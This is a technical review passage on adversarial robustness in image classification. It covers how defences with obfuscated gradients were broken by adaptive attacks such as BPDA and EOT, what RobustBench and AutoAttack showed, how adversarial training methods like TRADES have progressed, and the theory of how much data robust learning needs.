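By 2018, designers of defences routinely tested them against iterative attacks, but defences still failed under stronger ones. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed but not proven to be robust to white-box attackers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers circumvented six of these completely and one partially, within the threat model used in each defence's paper.

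Obfuscated gradients take three forms. One is shattered gradients, which result from an operation whose slope is zero, undefined or misleading. Rounding pixel values to coarse levels shatters gradients because the rounding function is flat almost everywhere.

The way round it is called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence when computing the network's output, but replaces the awkward step with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. A preprocessing step g usually changes the image only slightly, so the simplest substitute treats it as if it did nothing:

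$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x = g(x)}$$

The attacker preprocesses the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and applies that gradient to the original image. The direction is slightly wrong at each step, but accurate enough for the attack to work over many steps. Using the substitute in the forward pass as well as the backward pass works much worse, because the attack then targets a different network.

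Stochastic gradients come from randomness at the time of classification. One ImageNet defence resized each image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and then placed it at random within a frame of 331. A change that works for one size and position may fail for the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) handles this by averaging the gradient over n random draws r₁ to rₙ:

$$\text{averaged gradient} = \frac{\nabla_x f(x; r_1) + \nabla_x f(x; r_2) + \dots + \nabla_x f(x; r_n)}{n}$$

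"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization", which proposed the resizing defence, dismissed an attack over many random patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack and reduced accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten random trials. Another defence switched off random units, and ten random draws per attack step were enough to defeat it.

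Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long computation before classifying. PixelDefend, for example, used a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one, pixel by pixel. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all these steps, and the product can become extremely small or extremely large. The attacker can apply BPDA here too, or can avoid differentiating through the computation by searching only among images it would leave unchanged.

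The next table compares claimed accuracy with corrected accuracy for the defences where this is possible. Budgets differ between rows, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Defence | Dataset | Claimed | After the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, including rounding and JPEG compression | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
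| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |

The new attacks reduced the other three defences to 0%, 5% and 55% accuracy. The 55% was for Defense-GAN, which the attacks only partly broke and whose designers had claimed robustness only on MNIST.

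The last two defences in the table did not obfuscate gradients, and both were forms of adversarial training. Thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a string of on/off digits, made adversarial training less effective. The network trained against a weak attack adapted to the encoding, so it never learned to resist a strong one.

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients:

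- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The original results for thermometer encoding already showed one of these signs. Examples built on a different network cut its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which should have been stronger, left it at 80%. But a defence that shows none of the signs may still be weak. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticised researchers for treating the list of signs as a sufficient test, which Athalye and colleagues had never said it was.

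### Thirteen defences that had passed adaptive tests

These results changed how researchers tested defences. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen recent defences from the three main machine-learning conferences to represent different ideas, and circumvented all thirteen without needing new techniques. Many of the original tests had reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one.

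Xiao and colleagues (2020) designed the k-winners-take-all defence to destroy the gradients, which is partly why it is a good example of how a defence is proposed and then broken. Ordinary networks pass each layer's outputs through a function that sets negative values to zero and keeps positive ones. This function has a kink but no jumps. The defence replaces it with a rule that keeps the k largest outputs in a layer and sets the rest to zero. If k is 10% of a layer's 1,000 outputs, the output ranked 100th keeps its value and the one ranked 101st becomes zero. A tiny change to the image can swap their ranks, which alters what the next layer receives and can cause more swaps there.

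The paper reported that a small ResNet-18 network with this rule had a robust accuracy of 13.1% on CIFAR-10, or 50.0% when combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that the attacks used to measure these figures ran for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. The paper also relied on transferring adversarial examples from a separately trained copy of the network, and called this the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues replied that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can hardly disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

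Running PGD for 400 steps did not solve the problem. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. The researchers then plotted the network's scores as they moved away from an image in a random direction. Even within 0.1% of the brightness range, about a thirtieth of the change the attack was allowed to make, the scores formed flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. The gradient was correct within each stretch but did not help predict the scores beyond it.

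The final attack therefore ignored the local slope and estimated the overall trend. At each step, it averaged over 20,000 random changes about as large as the budget, which smoothed out the jumps, and moved the image in the resulting direction. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the plain network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one, so the defence had ruined the adversarial training it was supposed to improve.

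The attack needs a lot of computation, at two million random changes per image, but that doesn't make the defence robust. Robust accuracy depends on whether an adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget. Athalye and colleagues had already argued that a network is no more robust if finding the same adversarial examples takes ten seconds instead of one.

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth and colleagues, 2019), another of the thirteen, proposed a detector based on the assumption that random noise disturbs the logits of attacked images more than those of normal ones. Roth and colleagues reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that this result depended on the particular attacks used. PGD makes the network abnormally confident in the wrong label, while the attack from 2016 stops just past the boundary between classes, where noise easily reverses the result. So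 they changed the attacked image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector caught 17% of these attacks, and none once the researchers also averaged over the noise.

Some of the other failures were due to programming accidents. One defence ended by taking the exponential of each score and then the logarithm of the result, which changes nothing in exact arithmetic. On a computer, this step made the gradients unstable, and removing it broke the defence. Another defence was random enough to misclassify an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker could succeed by submitting the same image repeatedly.

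### Why the attacker has the easier task

The order in which the two sides move helps explain these failures. The designer has to anticipate future attacks when testing a defence, then publishes a fixed network. The attacker can study that network and try as many ideas as needed. Against the defence in *The Odds are Odd*, the attackers' first idea almost worked and their second succeeded.

The attacker also needs to find only one permitted version of each image that the network mislabels. If each of an image's 3,072 values can move by up to 8 levels in either direction, each value has 17 possible settings, and the image has about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions, all of which a robust network must label correctly.

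A failed attack proves little about a defence. Carlini and Wagner advised designers to work out why an attack failed before counting the failure as evidence of robustness. For distilled networks, this would have shown that the attacks failed because gradients were rounded to zero.

### AutoAttack and the leaderboard

Adapting an attack by hand takes skill and time, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no one can automate it fully. In the same year, however, Croce and Hein ran a fixed test, AutoAttack, on more than 50 published models. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. RobustBench lists four defences from 2019 and 2020 that classify 89% to 94% of clean images correctly, but only 0% to 1.35% under AutoAttack.

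AutoAttack's advantage came from better losses and step sizes, and from using several kinds of attack. Extra computation does not explain the difference, since AutoAttack used about as much computation as the original tests did on average.

AutoAttack ended many poorly supported claims of robustness, but it can still overestimate the robustness of defences that add a component to a robust network. MeanSparse, from 2024, is an add-on that replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself. This is meant to block small disturbances, but it also makes the gradient zero for those values, as rounding does. The table compares RobustBench's CIFAR-10 scores for networks with MeanSparse or one other add-on with the scores for the same networks without it.

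| Add-on and original network | AutoAttack score | Lowest known score | Original network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on Bartoldson and colleagues' network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on Peng and colleagues' network | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Stable neural ODE on a WideResNet-70-16 from 2021 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

MeanSparse's lower scores came from combining AutoAttack's own gradient attacks with BPDA, a technique from 2018. The neural ODE replaces part of the network with a system of equations meant to settle into stable states. An attacker could build adversarial examples on the original network and transfer them to the neural ODE. In all three cases, the apparent improvement was a measurement error, and the defended network's lowest known score is below that of the network without the add-on.

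### Purification and ensembles

Diffusion purification revived the idea behind PixelDefend with a much better generative model. The defence adds random noise to an incoming image, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps, and classifies the result. This is meant to remove the attacker's changes along with the noise. Nie and colleagues (2022) reported 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with this method, which would have topped the leaderboard at the time.

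The defence is random and very deep, so it is prone to two of the three kinds of obfuscated gradients. According to Talluri's summary, Kassis and colleagues (2025) found that earlier evaluations had computed the gradients through the denoising steps incorrectly and sampled too little of the randomness. When they corrected both mistakes, the robustness collapsed, even for versions that purify an image several times and take a majority vote. A second group reached the same conclusion with its own testing framework, DiffHammer.

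Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried an ensemble that combines predictions from several layers of a network, which receives noisy copies of the image at several resolutions. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the randomness and the method of combining predictions masked the gradients, and standard adaptive attacks removed most of the claimed robustness.

### A claim from 2026

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, almost three points above the leaderboard's record, for a network trained without attacked images. The network consists of artificial oscillators, units that rotate and pull their neighbours into step. This design is meant to stop a disturbance to a few units from spreading, because the others pull them back. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another,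 and then learns to classify. Training it took about 1/360 of the computation used to train Bartoldson and colleagues' network. If the result held, it would be the most important advance since adversarial training.

The record is not directly comparable, however. The oscillators start in random positions, so the researchers used a version of AutoAttack for randomised networks. This version runs two gradient-based attacks, averaging each gradient over 20 random draws, and omits FAB and Square Attack. They ran Square Attack separately, and it left accuracy at 81.81%, which is reassuring because it was less effective than the white-box attacks.

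In another check, Habibi and colleagues built adversarial examples on an ordinary ResNet-50 and transferred them to the oscillator network, whose accuracy fell to 70.59%. This attack uses no knowledge of the target, yet it lowered accuracy by six points more than the white-box attacks did, which is one of the warning signs from 2018. The network's robust accuracy is therefore at most 70.59%, below the record. They acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the figure further.

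In another of the paper's experiments, letting the oscillators rotate in four dimensions instead of two raised clean accuracy from 86.81% to 92.06% but reduced robust accuracy from 76.63% to 0.03%. The researchers suggest that two dimensions keep the units tightly coupled, which prevents a disturbance from growing. But the results would look the same if the two-dimensional version merely had gradients that are hard for attacks to follow. The random starting positions probably aren't what hinders the attacks, since a version without randomness scored 76.81%. The paper tests only general-purpose attacks. An attack designed for the oscillators could show which explanation is right, and it would probably produce a much lower score, given what happened to earlier defences with the same warning sign.

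### Testing by AI agents

Much of the delay between a claim and its correction is the time it takes an expert to study the defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured whether agents built on large language models can do this work alone. The agent broke 75% of defences written in the style of homework exercises, but only 13% of those in real research code. With a stronger language model, the figures were 54% and 21%. The gap suggests that much of the difficulty is in untangling other people's code, and that homework-style exercises are a poor measure of this skill. These results date from March 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since then, so current ones can probably break many more defences.

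Talluri's AUTO-ART, a more conventional approach, is a toolkit of more than 50 attacks that checks for masked gradients before running the computationally intensive ones. In a test on CIFAR-10 networks from the leaderboard, 92% of the configurations it flagged did have masked gradients. Such a check would help most with new kinds of defence, where nobody yet knows which attack to try.

### Which scores have held up

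Adversarial training held up better than most other defences. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy under attack for Mądry and colleagues' method in 2018, and AutoAttack lowered this to 44.04% two years later. Over the same period, attacks reduced the accuracy of most rival defences to nearly zero.

RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list shows the same contrast. For 16 entries, another attack has produced a lower score than AutoAttack did. Eleven of these are networks with ordinary adversarial training, and their scores fell by at most 0.13 points. The other five either contain an unusual component or combine several networks, and their scores fell by 0.37 to 11.1 points. The comparison somewhat favours the eleven, because the extra attack on them closely resembled those in AutoAttack, while most of the other five faced attacks adapted to their weak points. Still, adversarially trained networks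 have been the main target of new attacks for years, and those attacks have lowered their scores only slightly below AutoAttack's.

Adversarial training held up better because it leaves the network's ordinary operations in place, so gradients remain informative, and because it trains the network on examples produced by a strong attack. Most of the failed defences were attempts to get robustness with less effort by adding a component or a test around a fragile network. When they failed, many of the gains that researchers thought they had made between 2015 and 2020 disappeared, and adversarial training, a method from 2017, remained the basis for nearly everything at the top of the leaderboard.

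Even adversarial training can mask gradients. Talluri reports that Li and colleagues (2025) found this in TRADES, a popular variant, under some choices of batch size, learning rate and the weight given to robustness.

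## What have better training methods added?

Adversarial training withstood the attacks that defeated most other defences, and researchers have been refining it since 2017. Their refinements raised the best listed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44% to 58%, using one fixed network and no outside training images. Perhaps half of that gain came from better training settings, above all stopping training sooner.

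### One training step and its cost

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues updated the network's weights as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and randomly crop and flip them.
2. Attack each image with PGD, using a random start and seven steps of 2 levels each.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, using their correct labels, and adjust the weights to reduce it. The clean versions play no part in this update.

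Seven steps of 2 levels add up to 14, so a pixel value that starts near one end of its permitted range can almost reach the other. The researchers attacked each image only once per pass through the data, because they would attack it again from a new random start in the next pass. The same network design reached a clean accuracy of 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

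Most of the computation goes into the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues counted it in forward passes, where one forward pass is the work of running a batch through the network once. An ordinary update takes about three, one to run the images forward and two to compute gradients for the weights. An attack step takes about two, since it needs gradients only for the pixels. Their recipe has ten attack steps (20 passes), one run on the clean images (1), two runs to compute the loss (2) and a backward pass through both clean and attacked images (4). The total is 27 passes, or nine times an ordinary update, as mentioned earlier. By the same count, the seven-step version from 2017 takes 17 passes, nearly six times an ordinary update.

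### TRADES

The best-known change to the loss is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived from a theoretical bound on the robust error. Instead of training only on attacked images, it gives the network two separate goals:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) + \beta \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \leq \varepsilon} D\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big) \right]$$

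Here f_θ(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for image x. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, D measures how much the probabilities change under attack, usually as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The number β sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy. (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ.)

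A high β favours networks that are less confident but whose predictions change less under attack. Suppose, in a made-up example with two classes, that network A gives a picture of a cat a 70% probability of "cat", and an attack lowers this to 50%. Its first term is 0.36 and its divergence is 0.08. Network B gives 60% with or without the attack, so its first term is 0.51 and its divergence is zero. With β = 1, A has the lower total, at 0.44 against 0.51. With β = 6, A's total rises to 0.85, so B has the lower total.

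The attack also changes to look for the image whose probabilities differ most from those of the clean image, ignoring the correct label. This difference and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so the attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy. Because the second term doesn't use the label, it also works on unlabelled images.

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of β on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and an attack of 20 PGD steps:

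| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The first increases in β add much more accuracy under attack than they take away from clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 added 18 points of accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy by 4 points, while raising it from 3 to 5 added 1 point and lowered clean accuracy by 2.

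On WideResNet-34-10 with β = 6, TRADES kept 56.61% accuracy under the 20-step attack, compared with 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' method. TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions. A year later, however, another group got nearly the same result with Mądry and colleagues' 2017 loss, which suggests that the advance in training was smaller than it had looked.

### Robust overfitting

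People who train ordinary networks usually continue for as long as is practical, because accuracy on new images tends to keep improving even after the network fits its training images perfectly. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that continuing adversarial training can instead reduce accuracy on attacked test images. When they repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, this accuracy peaked at 56.8% soon after the 100th pass through the data, when the schedule first cut the learning rate (the size of the weight updates). It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the network kept improving on attacked training images.

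Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. The table gives accuracy under a PGD attack. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset and budget | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, L∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
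| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The obvious remedy is early stopping, which means saving the network as it was when it performed best. With this change, Mądry and colleagues' method scored 56.8%, about the same as the 56.6% reported for TRADES. TRADES itself depended on early stopping. When Rice and colleagues ran it to the end, its accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. They concluded that early stopping could match almost all the recent gains from new training algorithms.

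Smoother learning-rate schedules made accuracy change more smoothly during training but lowered its peak, and larger networks still overfitted. Penalising large weights, cutting out parts of the training images and blending pairs of images all reduced overfitting, but none improved much on early stopping. Training on additional unlabelled images could beat early stopping at selected points in training, although accuracy varied wildly from one pass through the data to the next.

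Two things weaken the comparison slightly. Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point by looking at test accuracy, which inflates the result a little, though they found that the TRADES result relied on the same practice. They also used a ten-step PGD attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack. But Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a similar result under AutoAttack in *Robust Alignment*, where they trained WideResNet-28-10 with both methods and kept the best version from each run. Over three runs, the 2017 method averaged 50.96% and TRADES averaged 51.88%, a lead of less than one point, compared with more than nine in the original TRADES paper.

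### Perturbing and averaging the weights

Once researchers knew about robust overfitting, they looked for training methods that would prevent it. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) extends the worst-case idea from the image to the network:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{\lVert v\rVert \leq \gamma\lVert\theta\rVert} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta + v,\, x+\delta,\, y) \right]$$

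After attacking the images, the method finds a small change v to the weights that raises the loss further. In each layer, the constant γ limits the size of v to a small fraction of the size of the weights. The method then computes the gradient at the altered weights but applies the update to the original ones. This steers training towards weights that keep the loss low even when changed slightly, which is intended to help the network do better on new images.

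*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) examined where the benefit of weight perturbation comes from. Small weight changes somewhat raised the best robust accuracy reached during training, but large ones lowered it substantially, which the paper attributes to the network having to use capacity to resist them. Most of the improvement came from suppressing robust overfitting. Weight perturbation is therefore partly a substitute for early stopping, and the benefits of the two don't simply add up.

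Weight averaging is simpler. During training, the computer keeps a second copy of the weights and after each update moves it slightly towards the current ones:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \tau\bar\theta + (1-\tau)\theta$$

With τ = 0.995, as in Bartoldson and colleagues' recipe, the averaged copy of the network reflects roughly the last 200 updates. Researchers test this copy. The averaging evens out the fluctuations between updates and adds almost no computation to training.

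On PreActResNet-18, a small network, weight averaging is nearly as effective as weight perturbation and takes much less computation. Wang, Ye and colleagues collected AutoAttack scores of 49.89% for averaging and 50.09% for perturbation. But Singh and colleagues saw little or no effect on robustness from averaging in their ImageNet experiments.

### Changing the network

Adversarial training requires a network with more capacity than ordinary training does. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks classified digits well after ordinary training, but gave every image the same label when trained on attacked digits. Larger networks are an obvious response, but researchers have also looked for designs that make better use of their weights.

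Architectural changes have brought only small gains on CIFAR-10. Peng and colleagues (2023) rebalanced the depth and width of a WideResNet and gave its blocks a component that reweights their internal channels. Their record was only 0.38 points above that of the standard design. Another common change is to replace ReLU, the usual activation function, which has a kink at zero, with a smooth function such as GELU or SiLU. According to Singh and colleagues, earlier studies found that smooth functions improve robustness on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and Bartoldson and colleagues used SiLU in all their networks.

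Singh and colleagues' results allow a comparison between design and training on ImageNet. Their main design change was to the stem, the first layers of the network. Many modern networks start by cutting the image into separate patches. The researchers replaced this with convolutional layers that shrink the image gradually. The table shows how much each step contributed to the overall gain of ConvNeXt-T, the convolutional network discussed earlier:

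| Change | Robust accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Basic recipe | 37.1% | |
| Start from a network trained on clean images | 41.6% | 4.5 |
| Distort the training images heavily | 46.5% | 4.9 |
| Train for 300 passes instead of 50 | 48.6% | 2.1 |
| Replace the stem | 49.5% | 0.9 |

Training accounted for 11.5 of the 12.4 points. The first two changes depended on each other, because training ConvNeXt from random weights on heavily distorted images failed.

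The new stem helped ViT-S, a small vision transformer, more, raising its final score from 44.0% to 48.1%. The stem also helped against types of attack not used in training. It raised the accuracy of ConvNeXt-T, trained only on L∞ attacks, from 38.0% to 48.4% under an L2 attack. A leaderboard that ranks networks by L∞ robustness would not show most of that improvement.

### Training with a one-step attack

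Faster training would let researchers try more ideas, and the simplest way to speed it up is to attack each image with one step instead of seven or ten. By the count above, a one-step update takes about 5 forward passes instead of 17. Training with FGSM, a one-step attack, had failed for Mądry and colleagues, but Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in "Fast is better than free" that it could work if the attack started from a random point. RobustBench gives their PreActResNet-18 a robust accuracy of 43.21%, less than a percentage point below that of Mądry and colleagues' WideResNet, which has about four times as many weights.

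The method is unstable, however. Accuracy against PGD can rise normally for many passes through the data and then drop almost to zero within about one pass, while accuracy against the one-step attack stays high or even improves. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. Rice and colleagues treat it as distinct from robust overfitting, a gradual decline that also affects multi-step training.

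The cause is the attack's single step, which finds a strong adversarial example only if the loss is close to linear across the permitted range. Mądry and colleagues noted that this often holds for small budgets, where FGSM and PGD find similar images. At larger budgets, the network can learn a loss surface that curves so sharply that a single full-sized step lands on an image the network still classifies correctly. Training has then, in effect, obfuscated the network's gradients, so the training loss is low even though an attack with smaller steps can still find adversarial examples.

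One defence is to test the network with PGD during training and stop when accuracy collapses. "Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" (2020) proposed penalising the network when the gradient at an image differs from that at a random nearby point, which keeps the loss closer to linear. This method reached 43.93% on the same small design. "Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing" improved the starting point of the attack and reached 51.12% on WideResNet-34-10. One-step training can therefore do better than the original seven-step method, but it is still well behind the best multi-step results on the same network.

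TRADES can go wrong in a related way. Its second term is small if the network is stable, but also if the inner attack fails to find a bad image. Li and colleagues (2025) found that TRADES masks gradients under some settings, and this may be why. The published TRADES network shows little sign of the problem. Increasing the attack from 20 to 1,000 steps lowered its accuracy only from 56.61% to 56.43%, and AutoAttack lowered it to 53.08%. That drop of 3.5 points is close to the 3 points that Mądry and colleagues' method lost between the same 20-step attack and AutoAttack. The risk is mainly in new variants and unusual settings, where a PGD score alone could be misleading.

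### Gains on a fixed network

The leaderboard's overall record reflects larger networks and more data as well as better methods. Size alone can change a score noticeably. For example, LAS-AT, a 2022 method, scored 56.26% on WideResNet-34-10 and 57.61% on the much larger WideResNet-70-16. To isolate the effect of the methods, the next table includes only RobustBench entries that trained WideResNet-34-10 without outside images. The two entries from 2022 are *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, on how to distort the training images, and *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, on training with larger budgets.

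| Year | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2020 | Adversarial weight perturbation | 85.36% | 56.17% |
| 2022 | Improved augmentation | 88.71% | 57.81% |
| 2022 | Training with larger budgets | 85.32% | 58.04% |

The TRADES network was tested against slightly smaller perturbations, up to 7.9/255 instead of 8/255, so its score is a little too high. The 2022 network with improved augmentation is arguably the best of the five, because it loses only 0.23 points of robust accuracy and gains 3.4 points of clean accuracy.

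Robust accuracy rose by 12 points in the first three years and by 2 points in the next two years. RobustBench has listed no higher score for this network since then, and its two entries from 2024 score 57.09% and 57.30%. The 14-point gain is just under half of the 30-point rise in the overall record. This share is approximate, because a better method may also get more out of extra data.

New algorithms probably contributed less than 14 points. Wang, Ye and colleagues got 50.96% from the 2017 method on WideResNet-28-10, a slightly smaller network. About 7 of the 14 points therefore seem to come from early stopping and other ordinary training choices, and the other 7 from the new losses, weight perturbation and augmentation combined.

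Papers from 2026 report gains over their own baselines but do not beat this record. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* reports that an add-on that rescales a network's internal signals raised the accuracy of WideResNet-34-10 under AutoAttack from 48.18% to 51.62%. That is still 4.5 points below what weight perturbation achieved on the same network in 2020. Part of the reported gain may come from a weak starting point, since the paper's TRADES baseline scores 49.33% while the original TRADES network scores 53.08%. On ResNet-18, the add-on improved accuracy by 9.5 points under 20 steps of PGD but by only 3 under AutoAttack, which suggests that part of the PGD gain comes from making the network harder for PGD to attack rather than more robust.

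Wang, Ye and colleagues made a more careful comparison. Their method weakens the attack on training images close to the boundary between classes, and adds a term that makes the network's output change more smoothly between altered versions of an image. Combined with a strong existing recipe, it reached 51.65% robust accuracy on PreActResNet-18, compared with 50.75% for the best of the 11 earlier methods they list. With simpler recipes, its best version beat the best baseline on CIFAR-10 by only about 0.2 points, less than the typical variation between training runs. RobustBench lists a higher robust accuracy, 52.48%, for ResNet-18, a very similar network, trained with the improved augmentation of 2022. That network also has higher clean accuracy, 85.71% against 82.76%, although the main aim of Wang, Ye and colleagues was a better balance between clean and robust accuracy.

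The training recipe behind the current record is also old. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten PGD steps, TRADES with β = 5, weight averaging, and slightly softened labels. The newest of these is TRADES, from 2019. They did not use weight perturbation. Their network differed from its predecessors in the quantity and quality of its synthetic images and in how they divided their computing power between the network and the data.

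## Can more data and computing power close the gap?

The 2024 record suggests that robustness mostly needs more training images and computation. If so, progress may have been slow simply because both were in short supply. Theory gives this idea some support.

### Why robust learning can need more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. An "image" is a list of d numbers, and there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1. The average image of class +1 is an unknown pattern θ*, in which each number is about 1 in size, and the average image of class −1 is the opposite pattern, −θ*. A coin flip chooses the label y, and the image is then

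$$x = y\,\theta^* + \text{noise},$$

where the noise on each number is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The researchers let σ grow to a constant times d^(1/4). For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image, d^(1/4) is 7.4, so the noise can easily drown out the pattern in any single value.

Ordinary classification still needs only one labelled example. The classifier uses that example, x, and its label, y, to set w = yx, then labels each new image x′ with the sign of w·x′. The pattern adds about d to the size of this score because its small contributions across all the values add up, while the noise mostly cancels out. With high probability, the classifier mislabels at most 1% of new images.

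Robust classification needs more examples than standard classification. An attacker can lower the score of a linear classifier by ε‖w‖₁, as in the example with cats and dogs. When w comes from a single example, it is mostly noise of about σ in each of d coordinates, so the attack lowers a score of about d by about εσd. The attack succeeds once ε is larger than roughly 1/σ. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in each coordinate to σ/√n, so the defender needs more than roughly ε²σ² examples. At the highest noise level, this number is proportional to ε²√d.

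Schmidt and colleagues proved this in both directions. For budgets between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼, the averaging classifier has a robust error of at most 1% if it has at least a constant times ε²√d examples. (For smaller budgets, one example is still enough.) They also proved that with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, every possible learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half, which is no better than giving every image the same label. The number of examples n that robust learning needs therefore satisfies

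$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\leq\; \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\leq\; c'$$

for two constants c and c′.

The proof of the lower bound uses an attacker who has seen the same examples as the learner. After a few noisy examples, the best estimate of θ* is a faint pattern. The attacker subtracts this pattern from images of class +1 and adds it to images of class −1. Given everything the learner has seen, the two classes now look the same, so no classifier can separate them. The attack stays within the budget as long as no value in the estimated pattern is larger than ε. With more examples, the estimate gets stronger until the attacker can no longer cancel it within the budget. One fixed change per class works against every algorithm, which fits Szegedy and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples often transfer between networks.

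The square root of d is about 55 for a CIFAR image, but robust learning on CIFAR-10 may not need 55 times as many images, because the theorem's constants are unspecified and photographs are not Gaussian noise around two patterns.

The amount of data needed for robustness depends heavily on the kind of data, as Schmidt and colleagues show with a second example, in which every value is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example. The handwritten digits of MNIST are almost pure black and white, which probably explains why robust accuracy on MNIST had already reached about 90%. Adding a rounding layer let networks reach good robustness on MNIST with far fewer images, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

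The researchers also looked for signs of a data shortage in real datasets. Their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified nearly all attacked training images but only 47% of attacked test images, so it could fit attacked images but generalised poorly to new ones. On SVHN, the collection of house numbers with more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off much earlier than robust accuracy as they added images. A shortage of data would produce both results, although they don't rule out other causes.

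### Images without labels

Labelled images are expensive, but robust learning may not need many more of them. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into two parts. The first measures how often the classifier is wrong on clean images, and the second measures how often an attack changes its answer. Only the first part depends on labels, so training on unlabelled images can reduce the second. The TRADES loss makes the same split.

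The 2019 record on RobustBench was 59.53% robust accuracy, set by a WideResNet-28-10 trained with extra unlabelled photographs. Without extra images, the same architecture still reached only about 54% in 2023, even with a newer training method.

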